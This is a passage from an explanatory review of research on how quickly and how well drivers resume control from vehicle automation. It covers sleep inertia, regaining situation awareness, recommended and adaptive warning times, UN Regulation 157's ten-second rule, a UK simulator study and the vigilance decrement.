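In the Athens review, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of this, but dangerous situations also make drivers respond faster and brake or swerve harder. Weaver and DeLucia found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair takeovers.

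### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

Most of this research leaves out drivers who are drowsy or asleep. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness because many papers did not record it. Only one of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed considered a driver who was asleep when an urgent request came. Yet drivers can doze off at any level of automation, and a Level 4 car might allow them to sleep.

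Drowsiness can build up while the driver is still awake. In two experiments that Jarosch and colleagues describe, drivers did either a monotonous task or a lively quiz. The two groups took over equally fast after 25 minutes, but after 50 minutes drivers doing the monotonous task took 2.33 seconds to brake, compared with 1.71 seconds for those doing the quiz.

A driver who has been asleep must also overcome sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and impaired thinking that can last up to 30 minutes after waking. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) used brain recordings to confirm that 31 drivers in a simulator were asleep before waking them. The drivers resumed control 15 seconds later and made more errors than they did when alert. They stayed in their lane very poorly for the first three minutes, and their speed was unsteady for at least ten minutes. In related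 experiments by Wörle's team, summarized in *Resync* (2021), sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds, and 60 seconds appeared to be enough time for a takeover.

The depth of a driver's sleep seems to matter more than its length. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then gave them the chance to nap for 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a simulator. The car then raised the reclined seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over. The length of the nap made little difference. Drivers who woke from the lightest stage of sleep were slower to take over than drivers who were already awake. Those who woke from deeper stages were not significantly slower, but they made more driving errors.

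After waking from deeper sleep, the drivers still showed signs of sleep in their brain activity, but their heart rate was raised. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the stress of having to act at once raised it. A driver in this state may press the button in time but still be unfit to drive.

Other experiments found less impairment. Hirsch, Diederichs and colleagues (*Sleep and take-over in automated driving*, 2020) had drivers take over 1, 7 or 15 minutes after waking and found no significant difference in driving between these groups and one that had not slept. They describe the takeovers after one minute as successful but hectic. Schwarze, Diederichs and colleagues (*Are Drivers Allowed to Sleep?*, 2023) also found no significant effect on driving after naps of 10 to 20 or 30 to 60 minutes, but they tested only 13 people and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

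Differences in method may explain much of the conflict. Wörle's and Tomzig's teams tested people who were short of sleep and had to act within seconds of waking. The drivers in the other two experiments were not sleep-deprived and had at least a minute. Schwarze and colleagues' drivers resumed control an average of 3.56 minutes after the alarm, but this is a poor measure of how fast they could have responded, because they first did a two-minute arithmetic test and the car asked them to take over only after about three minutes.

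Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes now treat resting and sleeping as separate conditions. *A Model of Driver Readiness After Sleep* (Hild, Lerch and Diederichs, 2026) distinguishes drivers who are ready to drive, relaxing, sleeping or affected by sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, a relaxed driver with closed eyes is ready after about ten seconds, while a sleeping driver needs at least two minutes.

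Waiting helps only some tired drivers. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues compared people who had just napped with sleepy people who had stayed awake. Both groups had trouble keeping to their lane at first. Over a ten-minute drive, the nappers recovered quickly and slowed down to compensate, but the sleepy drivers did neither.

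## Regaining an understanding of the scene and stable control

Drivers often make their first input two or three seconds after an urgent alert, but in experiments they took from about 7 to 40 seconds to understand the scene or steer steadily. Much of that range arises because the researchers measured different things.

### Rebuilding a traffic scene from memory

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed animated traffic clips to 34 people aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university. The clips showed the view from a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around it. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. When it stopped, viewers placed cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster or equally fast. For each scene, half the viewers saw a longer version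 and half a shorter one, both ending at the same moment, so the researchers could separate the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of the scene.

Viewers needed only about 3 seconds to put the cars in the right lanes. Errors in the number of cars did not fall significantly after 7 seconds, nor did errors in their positions after 12. Errors in speed were still falling between 12 and 20 seconds. A viewer can see where a car is in one look, but has to watch it for a while to judge its speed. Eye tracking fits this explanation, since viewers divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors in the first few seconds and later looked mostly at the road.

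More traffic slows the process down. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, fitted curves to the errors in the number of cars:

error with four cars = 0.018 + 0.261 e^(−0.824t)

error with six cars = 0.072 + 0.148 e^(−0.328t)

Here t is the viewing time in seconds, and the error is a fraction of the true number of cars. The first term is the error that remains however long people look. The second term shrinks to a tenth of its starting value after ln(10)/0.824 = 2.8 seconds with four cars and ln(10)/0.328 = 7.0 seconds with six. These times are rough because each curve has three parameters fitted to data from only six clip lengths.

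The 20-second result for speed partly reflects how small the differences were. No car was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the viewer's own, and some differed by only half that, which amounts to less than 4 metres in 3 seconds. *Take over! A video-clip study* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) tested 32 students with differences of 20 km/h. In clips without a hazard, errors in judging speed fell between 1 and 3 seconds of viewing but not significantly between 3 and 9. In clips where a car ahead braked to a standstill, they were still falling between 6 and 9 seconds. A driver can probably tell within a few seconds that a van is closing fast, but may need much longer if it is closing slowly.

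Real drivers may also need longer than these viewers, who had nothing else to do and knew that a test was coming. In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang had 30 people play a phone game while a video showed their car approaching a motorway exit. A takeover request came 6 to 60 seconds before the exit, and participants pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over. The video then stopped, and they answered 12 questions about their own car and two cars ahead.

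The share of correct answers rose from 64% with 6 seconds' warning to 84% with 16 seconds, but was only 67% with 60 seconds. Many people given a long warning could take over well before the exit, when there was less to see. After adjusting for how early people pressed the bar, Tan and Zhang found that awareness levelled off with 16 to 30 seconds' warning.

Extra time helped people see things more than it helped them interpret what they saw. When the warning increased from 6 to 18 seconds, the share of correct answers about what was visible, such as whether a car was signalling, rose from 60% to 88%. The share rose from 64% to 75% for questions about what this meant, and from 67% to 71% for questions about what the driver would have to do next. These scores exclude 35 trials in which the participant missed the exit.

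### Spotting hazards before they appear

Some researchers test whether drivers understand the scene by checking whether they look where a latent hazard may emerge. A latent hazard has not appeared yet, but a driver could anticipate it, such as a pedestrian who may step out from behind a truck stopped at a crossing.

In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) used a simulator to compare drivers who were in control throughout with drivers who took over from automation. The second group spent more than a minute on a task inside the car and were told not to look up. A tone then signalled them to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Drivers who were in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those given 4 seconds. Drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards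 equally well.

Vlakveld's team, whose work Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite, also found that a longer warning helped. Fifty people played a tablet game during a simulated drive of about 45 minutes. One group received takeover requests 4 seconds before they had to drive, and the other 6 seconds before. Eye tracking showed that the 4-second group looked at 29% of the latent hazards and the 6-second group at 47%. Neither group drove manually throughout, so we can't tell how many of the missed hazards people driving manually would also have missed.

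An American experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) tested 21 drivers with an average age of about 21. Each driver played solitaire, read, held a mock phone conversation or did nothing while the simulated car drove itself. The takeover request came 6 seconds before the hazard. Drivers looked at 92% to 96% of the hazards, with no significant difference between the tasks. The researchers concluded that 6 seconds was enough.

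However, their alert included a picture of the coming hazard, so the drivers knew what to look for. Some of the hazards were also easy to see, such as a roundabout or a car pulling out and stopping. The researchers say the result needs testing without the specific alert. It suggests that a more informative alert can save the driver some search time, even though Zhang and colleagues found that showing where a hazard was did not speed up the first input.

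### Steering steadily again

The longest of the commonly cited times comes from a University of Leeds study, *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), in which drivers aged 28 to 67 used a moving simulator to drive on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers then had to steer and control their speed for a minute before the automation resumed.

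Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off. The number then rose sharply and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers whose inattention had triggered the switch-off took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, and their gaze remained unsettled for up to 40 seconds.

The 40-second figure is less secure than its frequent use suggests. The paper reports results for 37 drivers, but 46 took part and 12 had missing data, which would leave 34. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of lane position over time used only 20 drivers, and the analysis of steering corrections used 24. The researchers also judged the settling time from the shape of a graph divided into 5-second steps.

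Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of cognitive load on drivers’ State and task performance*, criticise this method and propose a statistical one. They fit a straight line to the measurements after the handover, extend it second by second and take the point where it fits best as the end of the initial trend. They tested 38 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself, digits appeared on a phone and the driver had to say the current digit, the previous one or the one before that. The car then counted down for 10 seconds and handed over control.

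On the motorway, the car's average position in its lane settled 13 seconds after the handover for drivers who had done the easiest task, 17 for the middle one and 22 for the hardest. Counting from the start of the warning adds 10 seconds to each. This calculation excluded the first 10 seconds of driving, so it could not have produced a time much shorter than 13 seconds.

These differences in average position matter little for safety, since they amount to only about 3 centimetres between the easiest and hardest tasks. Weaving within the lane matters more, and it settled sooner, after 10 seconds for the hardest task and probably within 5 for the others. Drivers may still have been weaving more than normal after that, because the standard deviation levelled off at 0.3 to 0.5 metres, and Melnicuk and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.3 metres as the upper limit for normal driving. Speed and the distance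 to the car ahead did not settle within the minute.

Experienced drivers steer largely automatically, but to choose a suitable speed or lane they need to know what the traffic is doing. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues examined both with 16 drivers leaving a simulated traffic jam, who received either 5 or 50 seconds' warning. With the longer warning, drivers sped up sooner as the jam cleared and averaged 63.9 mph over the next minute, compared with 60.7 mph with the shorter one. The researchers take this as a sign of better awareness, although a driver can also speed up without having checked the mirrors.

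The steering results were less expected. After the short warning, drivers who had not been playing a tablet game took up to 25 seconds to stop weaving, but those who had been playing showed no clear settling period. The game may have kept them alert. Or the drivers without it may have turned the wheel to try to switch off the automation, which the experiment did not allow.

### What each measure misses

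The standard way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze a simulation, blank the screen and ask participants what was happening. Tan and Zhang used SAGAT, and asking people to rebuild a scene on a plan is a variant of it. Both methods test memory as well as awareness, because people forget where cars were while they are answering. People may also respond correctly to a car that they cannot place afterwards.

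In a study by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), participants chose after each driving clip whether to brake, move left, move right or leave the automation in control, and then rebuilt the scene. In some clips, a stationary car blocked the road ahead and another car blocked the left lane. Participants correctly chose to move right 90 times, but in 31% of those cases their rebuilt scene had no car nearby on the left.

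Across participants, accuracy about the number or positions of cars had almost no correlation with good decisions. Participants who made smaller errors about speed tended to decide better (a correlation of −0.43 between speed error and decision quality), although this result did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. If this result holds up, speed takes the longest to assess but is also the most useful information for deciding.

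Tracking a driver's gaze avoids the memory problem and does not interrupt the drive. But a driver can look at a car without registering it, or notice one without looking directly at it. Precision is also limited. The same researchers could not tell which lane a viewer was looking at when several cars were far ahead, even with a good eye tracker and a head support.

Driving performance shows whether the car is under control, but it is a poor measure of what the driver knows. Someone can keep to the lane without having seen a van alongside. Steady driving can also be misleading in the first few seconds after a takeover. In the Leeds experiment, the car weaved least just after the automation switched off, probably because the drivers had hardly begun to steer.

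Asking drivers whether they feel ready is simple but unreliable. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, viewers who said they had enough time did not make significantly fewer errors than those who said they did not. The experiment had about 30 participants, so it could have missed a modest relationship, but a car that hands over control when the driver feels ready relies on an untested judgement.

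### Braking before understanding

Drivers do not always need to understand the whole scene before they act. Someone who sees an obstacle ahead can brake first and assess the rest of the scene while slowing down. A warning shorter than the 7 to 20 seconds that people need to reconstruct a scene can therefore sometimes be safe.

Suppose the reader in the motorway example starts braking at 3 metres per second squared four seconds after the chime (both figures are invented). Nine seconds after the chime, when the car would have hit the load without braking, it is about 37 metres short of the load and has slowed from 120 to 66 km/h. The driver has had five more seconds to check for the van and can still stop in time by braking at 4.5 metres per second squared.

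People seem to favour braking when they are unsure. The students in the 2020 experiment gave 251 answers to the clips where only one neighbouring lane was free. They chose the free lane 189 times, braking 50 times and the blocked lane 4 times. These clips ended with the participant's car travelling at 100 km/h, about 20 metres from the stationary car. Even instant braking at 8 metres per second squared would have led to a collision at about 76 km/h, so braking is a safe default only if it starts early enough.

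Drivers also need to know something about what is behind them. A driver who brakes hard to avoid an obstacle may be hit by a lorry from behind, and fear of the obstacle can narrow attention. At the end of the 1-second clips, 48% of viewers were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was no hazard, compared with 10% when there was one.

Braking first does not help if the driver has not noticed the hazard. Drivers in the hazard-anticipation experiments had no visible obstacle to brake for, and slowing down after every alert would endanger the traffic behind. Drivers also cannot determine by braking whether, for example, there is room to merge, because that depends on the speeds of other cars. A driver therefore needs only a few seconds to start slowing for an obvious obstacle when the road behind is clear, but considerably longer to choose a gap in moving traffic.

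### End points and times

The table lists the main results. Their timings start at different moments, so subtracting one row from another would not give the length of a stage.

| End point | Time | Measured from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deliberate steering or braking, 5 or 7 s from an obstacle | 2.1 to 2.9 s on average | Takeover request | Gold and colleagues |
| Knowing which lane each car is in | About 3 s | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
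| Knowing how many cars there are | About 7 s | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
| Knowing where the cars are | Up to 12 s | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
| Knowing small differences in speed | 20 s or more | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
| Anticipating hazards as well as a driver who was in control | At least 8 s | Signal to take over | Samuel and colleagues |
| Awareness before a motorway exit levels off | 16 to 30 s of warning | Takeover request | Tan and Zhang |
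| Average lane position settles | 13 to 22 s, depending on the earlier task | Handover, 10 s after the warning begins | Melnicuk and colleagues |
| Weaving settles after a 5 s warning, no game beforehand | Up to 25 s | Handover | Pampel and colleagues |
| Steering corrections settle | 35 to 40 s | Automation switching off | Merat, Jamson and colleagues |

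## How much warning a system should give

After an alert, a driver may need two seconds to brake but twenty to judge how fast the surrounding cars are going. A driver who gets the takeover request too late has to rush, but one who gets it very early may put off responding or take it for a false alarm.

### The time budgets that researchers recommend

Many experimenters give distracted drivers a time budget of seven seconds. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues list eleven experiments, with the budgets each team tested and the one it recommended. Each row below is one experiment. The last column shows the takeover buffer, which is the recommended budget minus the typical takeover time.

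| Budgets tested | Speed | Recommended budget | Typical takeover time | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 s | 72 km/h | 5 s | not reported | – |
| 4, 7 s | 130 km/h | 7 s | 2.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 4, 7 s | 97 km/h | 7 s | 1.8 s | 5.2 s |
| 5, 7 s | 120 km/h | 7 s or more | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |
| 7 s | 120 km/h | more than 7 s | 3.1 s | 3.9 s |
| 4.5, 7.5 s | 72 km/h | 7.5 s | 1.9 s | 5.6 s |
| 4, 8 s | 110 km/h | 8 s | 2.8 s | 5.2 s |
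| 5, 8, 10 s | 64 km/h | 8 s or more | 2.5 s | 5.6 s |
| 10 s | 100 km/h | 10 s | 3.5 s | 6.5 s |
| 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 s | not reported | 10 s | 2.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 60 km/h | 15 s | 3.1 s | 11.9 s |

Across the ten experiments with known takeover times, the buffer averages 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. Liang and colleagues infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. If so, drivers need most of the warning time to check the traffic and complete the manoeuvre after they first touch the brake or turn the wheel.

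The six-second average depends heavily on the experiment at 60 km/h. Without it, the average buffer is 5.3 seconds. A bigger weakness is that in eight of the eleven experiments, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or the only one. An experiment that finds seven seconds better than four doesn't show whether nine would be better still.

The teams also had different aims. The team that tested warning times of up to 60 seconds recommended 10 because it wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. In another experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, judging by how the takeover felt. Speed matters too. Another team found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

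### Too little warning and too much

Liang and colleagues hypothesize from their review of the literature that takeover quality follows an inverted U as the time budget increases. With very little time, drivers overreact or crash. Takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond the time drivers need to respond, then peak and slowly get worse. The reviewers have not yet fitted this curve to data.

The evidence is stronger for the rising side of the curve. For example, Gold and colleagues found that drivers manoeuvred more harshly with five seconds' warning than with seven. On the falling side, the reviewers expect safety to stay high while takeovers become less efficient and less pleasant. They count drivers' feelings as part of the outcome, so where the curve peaks depends on how much weight a designer gives to comfort. For a designer who cares only about crashes, the curve might level off instead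 of falling.

Long warnings would still be dangerous if they led drivers to ignore requests. One team in the review suggested that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm because they look up and see nothing wrong. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites some evidence that drivers delay, from an experiment with two-stage warnings in which the first alert told drivers to get ready and the second told them to act. Drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the alerts, and they paid more attention to their non-driving task when the gap was nine seconds.

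There is little evidence for a particular best buffer. Q. Li's team gave drivers buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and the two Delft papers give different reasons for singling out 4 seconds. According to the 2026 review, it was the shortest buffer that met a preset limit on collisions. According to the 2025 paper, drivers completed every takeover successfully and preferred the 4-second buffer.

### Adapting the warning to the driver

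A system with a fixed time budget gives the same amount of warning to a driver who is watching the road and to one who is searching through a bag. An adaptive system would predict how long the driver will take to resume control in the current situation, then add a buffer.

The car could base its prediction on several kinds of information. Radar, lidar and GPS provide data on the traffic and the road, and the automation's records show how much time remains. Sensors on the wheel and pedals detect whether the driver is physically ready. Liang and colleagues consider all of these well validated. They rate questionnaires and past driving records lower because these give little information about the driver's current state. Wearable heart monitors are still experimental and prone to interference. Liang and colleagues are inconsistent about eye-tracking cameras, describing them as ready for use in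 the text but listing them as "emerging" in a table.

A statistical model then predicts takeover time from this information. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained a model on 466 simulator takeovers using XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Drivers responded faster when their situation awareness was better. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. However, the drivers rated their own awareness and capacity after each takeover, so a car could not use those ratings to decide when to issue the request. It would need other signs of awareness and capacity.

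The 2025 paper on adaptive budgets uses a Delft simulator experiment of the same design, also with 57 drivers. The car travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", and the driver had to change lanes. Each driver did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre, and afterwards said how many seconds they would have liked to add to or remove from the warning time.

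Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, felt less safe and were more likely to want extra time. Liang and colleagues found the best results with buffers of five to six seconds. Drivers with those buffers were more satisfied, felt less at risk and steered more gently than drivers with short ones.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because every driver had the same seven seconds of warning. The buffer was the time left after the driver's first input, so a driver with a six-second buffer had responded within one second. Such drivers may be more skilful or may have faced an easier situation. The experiment therefore cannot show that a slow driver would do as well with an earlier warning. It also cannot show whether buffers longer than seven seconds do harm, because no driver had one.

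The researchers also derived a rule from the drivers' preferences:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s, if the prediction is 3 s or less

time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s, if the prediction is more than 3 s

The rule has an odd step in it. A driver whose predicted takeover time is 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds' warning, while one whose predicted time is 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. The researchers' other formula, a straight line fitted to the same preferences, avoids the step:

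preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 s

On average, the two-part rule came 13% closer to the drivers' preferences than a fixed seven seconds did. This is a weak test of adaptation. Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably have come closer too. No driver experienced an adaptive budget. The researchers list this among the limitations and call for experiments in which the warning time changes.

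However good the prediction, the range of the car's sensors limits how much warning it can give. For the driver reading a book on the motorway, the formula in an earlier section predicted a takeover time of about 4.2 seconds. Adding 5.3 seconds gives a budget of 9.5 seconds, or 317 metres at 120 km/h, but the car detects the load at 300 metres. It can only issue the request at once and slow down to gain time. For this reason, Liang and colleagues intend adaptive budgets mainly for situations that are not urgent.

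### When the prediction is wrong

The buffer also has to absorb errors in the prediction:

time left after the first input = buffer + predicted takeover time − actual takeover time

A buffer of 5.3 seconds shrinks to 2.5 if a driver who is reading takes 7 seconds to resume control instead of the predicted 4.2, and grows to 7.5 if the driver takes only 2. Warning too early does little harm on a single occasion, but a system that often does so may teach drivers that they can wait before taking over.

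Predicting the average correctly can also leave some drivers with too little time. The curve fitted earlier to one group of young drivers had a mean of 3.6 seconds. Adding a six-second buffer gives a budget of 9.6 seconds, but on that curve about 1% of drivers would still not have touched the controls by the deadline. If the manoeuvre takes three seconds (an invented figure), about 6% would start it too late. A designer can reduce these shares by predicting a high percentile for each situation instead of the mean, but most drivers would then get a warning earlier than they need.

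A wrong prediction also makes it harder to assign blame. Liang and colleagues point out that after a crash with a short budget, the system's design may be at fault as well as the driver. If the budget was long, the manufacturer may accuse the driver of negligence, and the driver may reply that the generous warnings encouraged complacency. Liang and colleagues recommend telling drivers that the budget is an uncertain estimate, and standardising how investigators interpret the car's event recorder.

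### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It requires the car to issue one early enough to give "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but does not define how much time is sufficient. It does require that ten seconds normally pass after the demand before the car starts to stop by itself.

The driver can still take over after the ten seconds, while the car is bringing itself to a stop in what the regulation calls a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, although it may briefly brake harder to get the driver's attention. It must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. This may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself, but otherwise the car stops in its own lane. It then switches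 the automation off, and the driver cannot turn it on again until they restart the engine.

At a steady 120 km/h, a car covers 333 metres in the ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres. An unresponsive driver has about 18 seconds from the request until the car is stationary. If the car must be able to stop before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the system has to make the request at least 470 metres ahead, unless the car slows down first.

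The ten seconds do not apply after a severe fault. To help prevent slow responses, the regulation also requires the car to issue a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Whenever the car issues a request, it must switch off films, games and other entertainment on its built-in screens, but this does not affect a phone in the driver's hand.

A ten-second warning would meet ten of the eleven budgets recommended in the table above. It is probably too short for a driver who has to wake up first, or compare the speeds of several cars before choosing a gap.

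### Amendments and newer rules

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment that has applied since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The ten-second warning stayed the same, although a car covers 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

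The new UN regulation on automated driving systems is broader, covering cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheelers, but it is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the drafters were still changing its fallback requirements shortly before the vote. According to a United Nations legal notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless parties object within six months of the notice. That period was still running in early December 2026.

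The new regulation relies on a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer whose car still hands control to a person would presumably have to justify the warning time this way, and much of the evidence described so far would be too weak. The FIA, the international motoring federation, asks regulators in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* to clarify the role of this "fallback user", and argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

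### How British drivers used the time

In Britain, automated lane-keeping systems need approval under Regulation 157, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. British policy calls the person in such a car the user-in-charge, who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. The government commissioned the experiment in the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) to help decide what this person may safely do while the system is driving.

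The researchers tested 97 people in two simulators, at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. After two to four minutes of automated driving, the car prompted the participant to take over because roadworks lay ahead or a traffic jam had cleared. Participants had up to 30 seconds to do so. The researchers didn't tell them about the ten-second rule and instructed them only to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so".

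The table gives the mean takeover times and the share of participants who completely stopped the activity and put it away before driving.

| Activity | Takeover time, UCL | Takeover time, Loughborough | Put away, UCL | Put away, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12% | 83% |
| Wordsearch or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 80% | 83% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | 90% | 96% |
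| Film on a mounted phone | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 16% | 44% |
| Pretend popcorn | 4.02 s | 4.59 s | 81% | 79% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88% | 88% |
| Nothing, roadworks | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | – | – |
| Nothing, jam clearing | 3.08 s | 3.24 s | – | – |

Timing stopped at UCL when the participant used the wheel or pedals, but at Loughborough when the participant said "Ready to drive". The Loughborough results are less certain because they come from only 24 people, compared with 63 at UCL, after others were excluded for missing data or not following instructions.

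The average takeover time was well under ten seconds for every activity, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. The slowest participant had been reading a magazine. A real car that began to stop after ten seconds would have been stationary before that participant took over.

The Department for Transport report says that most participants took over within ten seconds but many took far longer. A rough estimate from the means and standard deviations, again using a lognormal curve, is that about 6% of responses at UCL and 9% at Loughborough took more than ten seconds after the phone game, compared with 3% or less when participants had nothing to do. The true shares are probably higher, because the analysis left out people who took more than 30 seconds or never took over. The curve is also only an approximation, since the times for many activities clustered around two or three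 values.

Many participants responded in time but had not finished their other activity. At UCL, more than four in five of those using a phone started to drive without properly stopping the film or game. Some had tried to pause it and given up. Others put the phone on the passenger seat with the game still playing music, then glanced back at it or reached over to turn it off while driving. A few participants drove holding a pen or cup. The researchers used a strict definition that counted an activity as unfinished if the phone was lying on the seat with its sound on, even if the driver ignored it.

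A fast takeover can therefore mean that the driver skipped a step. The report's summary makes this point about phones, but it also says magazine readers took over faster than others, which its own averages do not support. After taking over, participants at both sites looked mainly at the road and the speedometer, and rarely in the mirrors. Some also looked at the car's display, perhaps for an explanation of the takeover request.

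Ten seconds may be less adequate on the road than the experiment suggests. Participants expected a request within minutes, and the researchers excluded people who wear glasses. Someone who has to swap reading glasses for driving glasses may need several more seconds.

Training may help where a longer warning would not. An earlier British experiment, cited in the report, taught some drivers a routine of checking, assessing and then taking over. When asked to take over, these drivers spent 1.8 seconds looking back at their non-driving task, compared with 11.2 seconds for drivers who had only read an operating manual.

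## Watching for failures that come without an alert

When automation fails silently, such as when a Level 2 car misreads a lane marking, the driver has to notice the problem without a warning. Such failures are rare, and people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists have measured this effect, called the vigilance decrement, since the 1940s and still disagree about its cause.

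### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a screen. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer a watch lasted. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his main experiment in 1948.

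Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display, in which a pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps round a plain white background. Observers watched it for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of the early research.

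Many later experiments produced a similar curve. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. The decline can be much faster when the signal is hard to see. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most images stay on a screen for 0.8 seconds and a few stay for 1.12. Within three minutes, people become worse at picking out the longer ones.

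These curves are group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow them closely, so the half-hour figure does not establish how long a particular driver can safely keep watch.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, while urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone call differs from the other two effective measures because it interrupts the observer without providing much rest.

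### Missing more without seeing less

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them apart from harmless events, or may have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence of a signal, and that the amount varies but tends to be greater for real signals. The observer reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

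The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless events that the observer reports by mistake. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) = 1. A higher d′ means that the observer distinguishes signals from harmless events better. A higher c means that the observer demands more evidence before responding.

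Suppose someone watches for faults among many harmless events, with these invented results:

| | Early in the watch | Late in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Faults reported, out of 100 | 84 | 69 |
| False alarms, out of 1,000 harmless events | 159 | 67 |
| z(H) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| z(F) | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion, c | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Late in the watch, the observer misses 31 faults, up from 16 earlier, but can still tell faults from harmless events just as well. The extra misses occur entirely because the observer has become more cautious about reporting faults, which also prevents 92 false alarms.

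Caution can be rational when signals are rare. If p is the share of events that are real signals, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

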